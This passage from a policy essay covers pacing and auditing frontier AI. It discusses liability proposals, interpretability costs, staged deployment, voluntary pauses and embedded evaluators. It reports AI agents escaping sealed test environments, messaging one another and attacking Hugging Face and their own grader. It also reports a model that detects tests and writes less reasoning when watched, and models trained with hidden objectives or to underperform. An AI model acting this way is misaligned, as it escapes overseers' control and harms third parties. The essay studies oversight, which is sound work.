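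The rules become stricter as these properties combine. A system that is strong in two would need registration, independent audits and a safety case. One that is strong in all three would need approval before training, and later a safety case that guarantees a bounded risk of major harm. Nobody can yet give that guarantee for a frontier model, so for now the rule would in effect block such systems. Aguirre would also ban any model that takes more than 10²⁷ operations to train or runs at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, until governments agree to raise the limits.

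Banning only systems that combine all three properties rules out fewer tasks than any general ban would, because AI for medicine, transport and translation can work without at least one of them. It also puts little burden on developers who avoid the combination. But many companies want to sell systems with all three. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July could carry out long tasks by themselves and work at an expert level in at least one field, and the general-purpose models behind them would probably meet all three definitions.

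Aguirre proposes using liability law to change the competition. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would be liable for any harm, even without negligence, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Systems that are weak, narrow or passive would keep the usual, more lenient rules. A company's lawyers and insurers would have reasons to prefer the narrower product.

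Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes giving an international project a monopoly on large training runs meant to produce AI that can automate AI research or help to make engineered pathogens. Companies could still build everything else, and governments would subsidise helpful systems for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation. The author, whose research organisation studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks companies would accept this more readily than a blanket ban. One risk, which Aguirre's plan shares, is that a customer may be able to modify a permitted model until it can do what the rules forbid. For example, a short program can turn a passive model into a simple agent by sending it a goal, carrying out its suggestion, and asking it what to do next.

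### The measured price of understanding

None of these proposals shows what people would lose by insisting on a model whose mechanism they can trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring that loss in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. At OpenAI, they trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each artificial neuron then has only a few connections, so researchers have a chance of following them.

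The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while the model still performed well. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about one-sixteenth the size of the circuits in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another identifies it as single or double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text.

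Tracing a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. One model set the number of brackets to close by averaging a signal over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal, and when they tested one, the model closed too few brackets. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. For safety, being able to predict how a system will fail in untested conditions matters more than the size of the circuit.

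A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as a dense model of comparable ability. If that ratio held for larger models, a system that ordinarily takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train would need between 6 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁷. At the upper end, Aguirre's limit would allow a company to build the dense model but not the sparse one. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think better methods could reduce the computing power needed, and they hope to reach the ability of GPT-3, a model from 2020. But they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models.

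In a July 2026 study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined how much of such a model people can explain without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "after a word for speaking". They tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied.

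Suppose that removing a weight raises the model's prediction error from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.002. The rule has recovered 80% of the effect. Restoring the weight everywhere else should recover almost nothing. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The strictest count required a good average score over ten fresh samples of text.

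| Model | Type | Weights explained on one fresh sample | Weights explained reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python model | Sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Model trained on simple stories | Sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Model trained on simple stories | Dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude zero weights, which need no explanation. Sparse training clearly helps, and in the sparse models about a quarter of the weights with a large effect had a reliable rule. But 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable rule, and these models are tiny. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes or how it works together with thousands of others.

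A network can therefore have readable parts and still be unreadable as a whole. The main components of the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of their network. The corresponding components for counting brackets, a slightly harder task in a different model, have about 1,500. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing the task beforehand. They expect complex behaviour in more capable models to involve enormous circuits, and warn that such behaviour may "fundamentally defy simple description".

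Systems made of services have this problem too, even if every service is simple. Suppose one bookseller's program always charges 99% of a rival's price, and the rival's program always charges 127% of the first one's. Anyone can understand either rule in a few seconds, but together they raise the price by about 26% a round, and almost a hundredfold in 20 rounds. The combined effect of two rules is easy to work out on paper, but nobody could work out how a thousand services would interact.

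Gao and colleagues suggest a use for readable models that would take fewer resources. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a text, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. Developers might one day build a similar sparse model to study a single worrying behaviour, such as deception. This would help them understand the powerful system a little better, but they would still be using that system.

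### Why customers may prefer agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems that only answer questions will lose to systems that act. Part of the argument is economic. If a tool proposes 1,000 steps and a person takes five minutes to approve each one, the approvals take 83 hours, about two working weeks. A rival that lets its system act without asking saves that time and the reviewer's salary.

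The other part is about intelligence and is harder to address with regulation. A system that can act can also choose which data to look at, which calculation to run next and which experiment would settle a question. Those choices make it better at answering questions too. On this view, a company that removes agency to make its system safer will also make it less intelligent.

Developments since 2016 have mostly supported Gwern's argument, since companies now compete to sell models that carry out long tasks with tools. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can rank experiments by probability without wanting any particular result, and that plain, auditable code can carry out any actions still needed. This is a good answer for science, where a person can take an afternoon to choose the next experiment, but a much weaker one for defending a computer network, where an attacker may need only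 minutes. As in science, agents have less of an advantage where the law already requires a responsible person to approve each decision.

### Making more use of existing models

Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that the models people already have could be a simpler substitute for more powerful AI. She argues that if governments stopped companies from building anything stronger, people would still have ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and businesses and researchers would keep finding uses for them and studying them. She thinks these models could still transform science, medicine and the economy.

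This option would cost less than any of the redesigned systems, since companies have already paid for the training. There is also some evidence that existing models have unused abilities. Conjecture noted in 2023 that people were still discovering things GPT-3 could do, years after its release. Those discoveries included failures that nobody could explain, so people would be relying on systems that are familiar but that they do not understand. Developers can also keep improving existing models after pretraining, so a government would have to decide how much improvement still counts as use.

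Nobody knows which of the hoped-for advances need stronger models. Helping a hospital with its paperwork probably doesn't, but curing a particular cancer might. Competition is the obvious weakness of the slower approach, so Rodriguez wants rules that bind all companies at once.

### Finding a drug with a narrow predictor or a research agent

Suppose a team wants a molecule that blocks a protein involved in a disease without damaging the liver. It trains a narrow predictor on past laboratory measurements to estimate how strongly a molecule will bind to the protein and how toxic it will be. The team uses these estimates to rank a million candidates, then makes the best 500, tests them and adds the results to the training data. Nobody can trace how the predictor reaches its estimates, but the team checks them in the laboratory for the molecules it makes, and the predictor can't order chemicals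 or write to anybody.

A general research agent would try to do the whole job. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that takes a research project from first idea to finished paper, and one of its manuscripts passed peer review at a machine learning conference workshop. Other developers connect such systems to automated laboratories. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, reports that these combinations generate hypotheses, run experiments, process the results and start again, though the work is at an early stage. In the drug project, a good agent might notice that the team has chosen the wrong protein, whereas the narrow predictor would keep ranking molecules for that protein.

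Using the predictor instead of the agent may cause only a modest delay. A ten-year project might spend eight years on laboratory work and clinical trials that neither system can shorten, and two on analysis and decisions. If the predictor halved those two years, the project would take nine years. If the agent cut them to about a month, the project would take a little over eight. The agent would have a much larger advantage if it avoided a failed trial, or if it could run fifty projects at once with the same staff.

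A Scientist AI, if LawZero can build one, would fall somewhere in between. Suppose the best molecule harms liver cells and there are two equally likely explanations: the molecule itself is toxic, or the liver turns it into something toxic. The team could block the enzyme that makes this change. The cells would then have a 90% chance of surviving if the second explanation is right, and 10% if the first is. If the team instead tried a different dose, the chances would be 55% and 45%. A standard way to compare experiments is by how much each should reduce uncertainty, measured in bits. Settling a question with two equally likely answers takes one bit. Blocking the enzyme should reduce the uncertainty by about 0.53 bits, and changing the dose by about 0.007. The system can report both figures and leave the choice to the team.

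For this project, the narrow predictor does much of the work with acceptable drawbacks, and a predictor of the kind Bengio wants might do most of the rest. But a company that uses either one has no protection from a rival that uses an agent. Drug regulators judge the trial evidence regardless of which system proposed the molecule, so they don't reward a company for choosing the safer system.

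## What does staged deployment stop, and what does it miss?

A company that builds powerful opaque systems can still decide who gets to use them, and when. Most frontier developers have written rules for that decision. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, compares the rules of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The basic procedure is much the same in all of them.

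1. The company names an ability that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for it in advance.
2. It tests each new model for that ability.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. Some protect the weights from thieves, and others keep customers from using the dangerous ability.
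4. The company then widens access, restricts it or holds the model back.

Setting the threshold early helps, because a company that has just spent a fortune on a model has a strong incentive to find it safe. Tests can show that a model has an ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a practice network clearly can do so, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been given the wrong tools by the testers. A cautious company therefore acts as soon as it can't rule the ability out.

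### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI tested Astra, a model it had not yet released, and could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the strictest level in the company's Preparedness Framework, which then required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

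By 1 September, further tests had settled Astra's rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to receive this rating from OpenAI.

OpenAI released Astra two days later but kept its strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers. The safeguards on the public version can mistake legitimate work for an attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). When this happens in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the flagged action. When a program is using Astra through OpenAI's API, the safeguards stop its task, even if the task has nothing to do with security.

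Staged deployment suits this kind of danger. As long as the safeguards hold, a criminal with a ChatGPT subscription can't get an attack just by asking for one. OpenAI can widen access later if the safeguards work. These benefits make false alarms tolerable.

The procedure works less well when the worry is what a model will do of its own accord. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The Critical rating still holds, because Astra had demonstrated its hacking ability. But a threshold for hacking ability gives a company no rule for what to do when nobody can tell whether a model's good behaviour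 in a test is genuine.

### How companies loosened their promises to stop

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A month later Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, argued that such policies were "pauses done right". He reasoned that a company that promises to stop at a threshold until it has the safeguards has agreed to a pause with a clear trigger and end, which the Future of Life Institute's letter did not offer. The company can also make this promise without believing that danger is near. Another researcher, Siméon Campos, replied that the policies were risk management done wrong, because companies would continue scaling by default and chose their own thresholds without stating how much risk they would accept.

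Hubinger's case depended on companies keeping the promise once it became hard to keep. In 2025 OpenAI qualified its own promise by updating its framework to allow weaker safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the clause more guarded than Rodriguez's summary of it as cutting corners because someone else has. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them.

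In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. It said that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place, others would keep training and deploying models with weaker protections. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of its safety work instead, both of which it can revise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the new version sets no requirement that a model must meet before release. He also worries that a company with no duty to stop will not maintain the practical ability to do so.

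Any company that slows down alone has this problem, but giving in to it makes the frameworks weakest when a model is dangerous and a rival is close behind, which is when people most wanted them to work. Even so, OpenAI later held Astra back for several weeks, and Anthropic delayed a training run that its policy no longer required it to delay. Both delays were voluntary, and either company could decide differently next time.

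### Models that nobody outside has used

Restrictions on release cannot prevent harm that happens before release. In August, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that was somewhat more capable than any it had released and that it had no plans to release. The company was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

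A misaligned model could do a great deal of damage while still in-house. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic considers whether a model might quietly do poor work on safety research, plant flaws in code, tamper with the training data of later models, or copy itself out of the company. Developers also make mistakes at this stage. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi highlights lapses from Anthropic's August report, including agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

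The worst known incident of this kind took place during a safety test at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents were running a set of cybersecurity tests called ExploitGym in what should have been separate, sealed environments. About 95% of them ran an internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. The agents got out of their environments, found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board.

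More than 30 hours after the escape, agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and METR found that about 700 agents took part. They also tried to compromise the system grading them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. Amodei describes a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and attacked targets unrelated to their task. On either account, the agents may not have been trying to harm Hugging Face. They did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

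No rule about release could have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the model that most of the agents were running. Testers were carrying out the second step of the usual procedure, which checks whether a model is dangerous. If a model can break out of its test environment, the test itself needs safeguards, and the company has to choose them before it knows how capable the model is.

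### Checks before training and internal use

Anthropic's proposals for a law moved toward earlier checks during the autumn. In October, it suggested letting the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). In November, Amodei asked that companies be required to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, well before release. The assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security, and companies would have to disclose serious incidents.

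He also wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial release. It could do so when a model reached a capability threshold and the company's safety and security had not improved to match. A defined procedure would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. If such a rule had applied in July, OpenAI would have had to show that its test environment could contain the research model before running 1,200 agents.

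OpenAI has voluntarily adopted part of this approach. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the company relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's alignment. Teams of its strongest models regularly try to escape from the test environment so that staff can find the weaknesses first. Safety depends more on alignment later, when employees and then customers give the model access to real systems.

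thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that anyone can write a requirement that a reluctant company could not game. His example is Anthropic itself, which wrote one framework to comply with California's AI law, SB 53, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. A company can fill in every section of a risk report without learning anything it would rather not know. The power to block a model gives the report some force, but an official who uses that power needs to know how much risk is too much.

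### A limit of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposes a numerical limit on takeover risk as the most ambitious option in *How to pace the US frontier*. Outside assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and each company's average would have to stay below the limit.

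The group's example has three frontier companies and a limit of about 1% per company per month. It assumes that at full speed, AI would need 18 months to get from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost all intellectual work. That makes 3 × 18 = 54 company-months. The chance of at least one takeover is then

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 0.42

or about 42%. For comparison, the example puts the risk of going at full speed at 75%. It takes around 40% as the level the United States could reach by itself while staying ahead of China. The group offers all these figures only as an illustration.

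The calculation treats each month's risk as independent and uses the length of an unrestrained race. A slowdown would lengthen that period, and even a low monthly risk could then add up to a very dangerous total. If the period were 36 months and the limit stayed at 1%, the total would rise to about 66%, and the government would have to halve the monthly limit to bring it back to 42%.

Even a 1% risk is very high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow an aircraft a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread over the hours in a month, 1% is roughly 14,000 times that rate, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this but thinks that keeping the risk as low as 1% might be very hard while AI is improving rapidly.

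A risk limit is attractive because it rewards safety directly. A company that chooses a safer design lowers its risk estimate and can continue development, whereas under a cap on computing power it gains nothing from that design if it costs ten times as much to run. Expensive monitoring also lowers the risk estimate, as does giving a named person the authority to withdraw a misbehaving model. A risk limit would also slow companies most in the late stages, when the models are most dangerous but also most useful for safety research. A fixed cap on computing power causes most of its delay earlier, when the extra time is worth less.

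The group itself points out weaknesses in its proposal. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates. A government could use a disputed estimate to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a cap that applies equally to everyone. The limit also gives companies little reason to invest in research that will pay off only years later.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published on the project's own blog on 30 November, is much harsher. It considers a rule that a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must stop development if it cannot. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He adds that a spy could steal the recipe for a model that the company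 has rightly decided not to deploy, and that companies would have a reason to run fewer of the tests in which a model might misbehave.

These objections are strong against a rule that applies only to deployment, but weaker against the original proposal, whose assessors would judge a company's whole operation. Westover's other main objection applies to both. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The assessors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pushed for approval, and he expects that dangerous development would continue with official endorsement.

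Passing safety tests is weak evidence that a model is honest if a deceptive model can usually recognise a test. Suppose assessors think there is a 20% chance that a model is secretly working against its developers, and the model then passes every test. If an honest model would always pass them all and a deceptive one would do so 90% of the time, the chance of deception falls only to about 18%. To get it down to 1%, the assessors would need a set of tests that a deceptive model would pass no more than about 4% of the time. Developers are a long way from that, since Astra recognised around half of its tests.

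For now, then, a limit of 1% a month would depend on the assessors' opinions. METR's existing risk report, which drew on information that several companies shared, gives no numerical estimates. Westover would start with blunter limits on using AI for AI research, then develop a science of risk assessment in the time gained. His colleague Eli Lifland still thinks the government should have the power to block models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects contested judgements and many problems, but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

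### What the voluntary pauses changed

Companies have already stopped work several times without any such law.

| Period in 2026 | What the company held back | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Wider monitoring and more secure research systems |
| Late September | OpenAI: training of its most advanced models | Training without live internet access |
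| From late September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Stronger evidence of aligned behaviour required before release |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Better protection for weights and more staff on safety |

OpenAI's August pause followed both the Hugging Face incident and the first worrying results from Astra. It lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI now looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, has other models review that model's reasoning and actions, and alerts staff when something seems wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing power needed for these checks at about 20%.

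When OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitoring switched on, it found that its security team would have received an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have left more than a day to stop the attack. The replay was an easier test than a new incident, because the designers already knew what had happened. Containment failed again on 20 September, when a configuration error let a model in training reach the internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

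OpenAI then stopped training for the rest of the month, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Its models now practise on a large stored copy of web content. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that a company acting alone would think it worthwhile to cut its data centres off from the internet, because research teams might have to move into them. OpenAI needed only a short pause to build a workable form of this isolation, which addresses what went wrong in July more directly than any of the other changes.

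Anthropic's delay is different because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Improving security is a stronger reason for the delay than slowing AI. Other research continues, so the delay slows AI very little, and in Lifland's model it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

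Outsiders cannot check the delay. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved something, because it had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and it alone will decide whether it is satisfied.

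## What can auditors establish about an AI company?

An outsider with access to Anthropic's planning documents and chip schedules could probably determine within a few days whether the company really moved its training run from November to January. Finding out whether the finished model is honest would take the same person far longer, and they might never be sure. An auditor who can see a company's records can learn what it did, but predicting how a model will behave in new conditions is partly an unsolved scientific problem that access alone cannot solve.

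### Levels of access

The levels below run from the least access to the most.

| Access | What an auditor can confirm | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The company has a safety framework, and its reports are consistent with it | Whether the reports are true and complete |
| Answers to set questions | The company is on record about a particular point | Whether the answer is true, and anything the questions missed |
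| Tests on a finished model | The model has an ability, or misbehaves in certain conditions | Whether it lacks an ability, and how the company trained it and uses it in-house |
| Employee-like access | The company ran the tests it reported, and its private records match its public claims | Practices nobody wrote down, and the model's behaviour in untried conditions |
| Presence inside the company | Staff follow the safety rules from day to day | Work that staff keep from the evaluators |
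| Direct measurement of computer use | How much computing power the company used, and when | What the computation was for, and whether the resulting model is safe |

In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey that put set questions to AI companies, OpenAI answered that government institutes and three private testers had examined early and final versions of its o3 model, and that it reports their findings "where possible and relevant". The testers could have contradicted this answer if it were false, but the answer doesn't show which findings OpenAI considered irrelevant.

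Employee-like access and presence inside a company overlap. An evaluator with access to internal systems can compare a safety report with the test results behind it. An evaluator who also works in the company's offices may hear in casual conversation that a team skipped a test.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much the auditors have to take on trust. At the first level, the best practice of early 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The third and fourth levels are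 not yet feasible, so any audit possible today depends partly on the company's honesty.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal use of models, security and decision-making as well as released products. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each audit's conclusions hold, because a change to a model can make those conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and would benefit from more demand for them. The proposal would also impose strict rules on auditors, including accreditation that an oversight body could revoke.

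### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

Auditors' skill is hard to measure because nobody knows what an audit of a real model should find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked other people to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about these graders' supposed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases and conceal its reasons. The model also began to exploit biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general goal of getting high scores from its graders.

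Four teams had three days to find the model's objective, which they hadn't been told. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found it. They searched the data for clues and looked for recognisable concepts in the network's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. This is probably the best-known evidence that auditors need deep access, but it comes from one model and one unsuccessful team. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

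Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI agent that investigates other models. A single investigation found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised that to 42%. If the investigations were independent, at least one in a set of ten would find the objective about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but an auditor would still have to recognise the right answer.

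*AuditBench*, a 2026 study by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, tried this on a larger scale with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it did not admit to when asked. Their investigating agent did best with tools that only required talking to the model. Tools for examining the network's internals helped in some cases, but several tools that worked well by themselves did not make the agent more successful. I therefore take the 2025 result as good evidence for giving auditors the training data, but weaker evidence for giving them the weights.

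Britain's AI Security Institute ran a harder game in late 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their real ability, and another team could not reliably tell which ones. A little extra training brought out the concealed ability, so auditors who are allowed to retrain a copy of a model have an advantage. But the same training sometimes improved the other models too, which would lead to false accusations.

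In all these games except the British one, the auditors knew there was something to find. An auditor at a real company does not know this and may have to decide when to stop looking.

### What assessments of real companies have found

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. METR studied what the models could do, how well aligned they were and how closely the companies monitored them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs by itself without people knowing.

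The companies had to approve what METR disclosed, but METR states that they held back nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. METR published the report in May, and two months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR had described the general danger correctly, but a finding that something was "plausible" did not oblige any company to act.

The investigation of that attack shows how little outsiders may get to read. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days at OpenAI at first and six in total, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. To read all 70,000 of the agents' messages on site, each would have had to read about 3,900 a day, or eight a minute for eight hours. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead,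 and acknowledged that these had much worse judgement than human researchers.

Reading a sample doesn't solve the problem if serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 tasks, and an auditor reads n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

which is about 10% for 1,000 tasks. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to read about 30,000. Automated monitoring can narrow the search, but then the auditor also has to find out what the monitor misses.

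METR had more time at Anthropic for a separate study, which estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could also compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version.

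The public version of the report stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version estimated the speedup at just below twofold and added that more than twofold seemed plausible. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration. Outsiders could not have discovered this from public documents.

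But outsiders can't check METR's work very well either. Anthropic let the group publish its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make the findings harder to check, but argues that explaining the causes of the speed-up would help other companies to go faster. That is a reasonable worry for anyone who wants AI to slow down, but Anthropic also has a business motive for the redactions, since McCandlish says the information is commercially sensitive. A regulator who could read the full report in confidence would reduce this conflict between checking the findings and keeping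 the information from competitors.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

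Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says instead that Anthropic may remove such material from METR's publications. The difference matters because evaluators can take evidence they have seen into account even if they cannot publish it.

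OpenAI had promised similar access in September. On 16 November it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Three of the arrangements are detailed enough to compare.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
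| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves staff in advance; otherwise Apollo must involve the company | OpenAI provides researchers who can explain the tests |
| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Redactions; information from conversations needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Redactions; no results about models used only in-house |

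Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, because most of the agents in the July attack ran an internal model. If Transluce found something similar in December, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

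METR's part at OpenAI is also narrow. It had proposed a broad survey, but will instead look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. thezvi objects that none of the four projects involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator (thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). He still welcomes the projects as useful work by credible groups.

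In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If a problem never reached a formal report, employees are most likely to have mentioned it in ordinary messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

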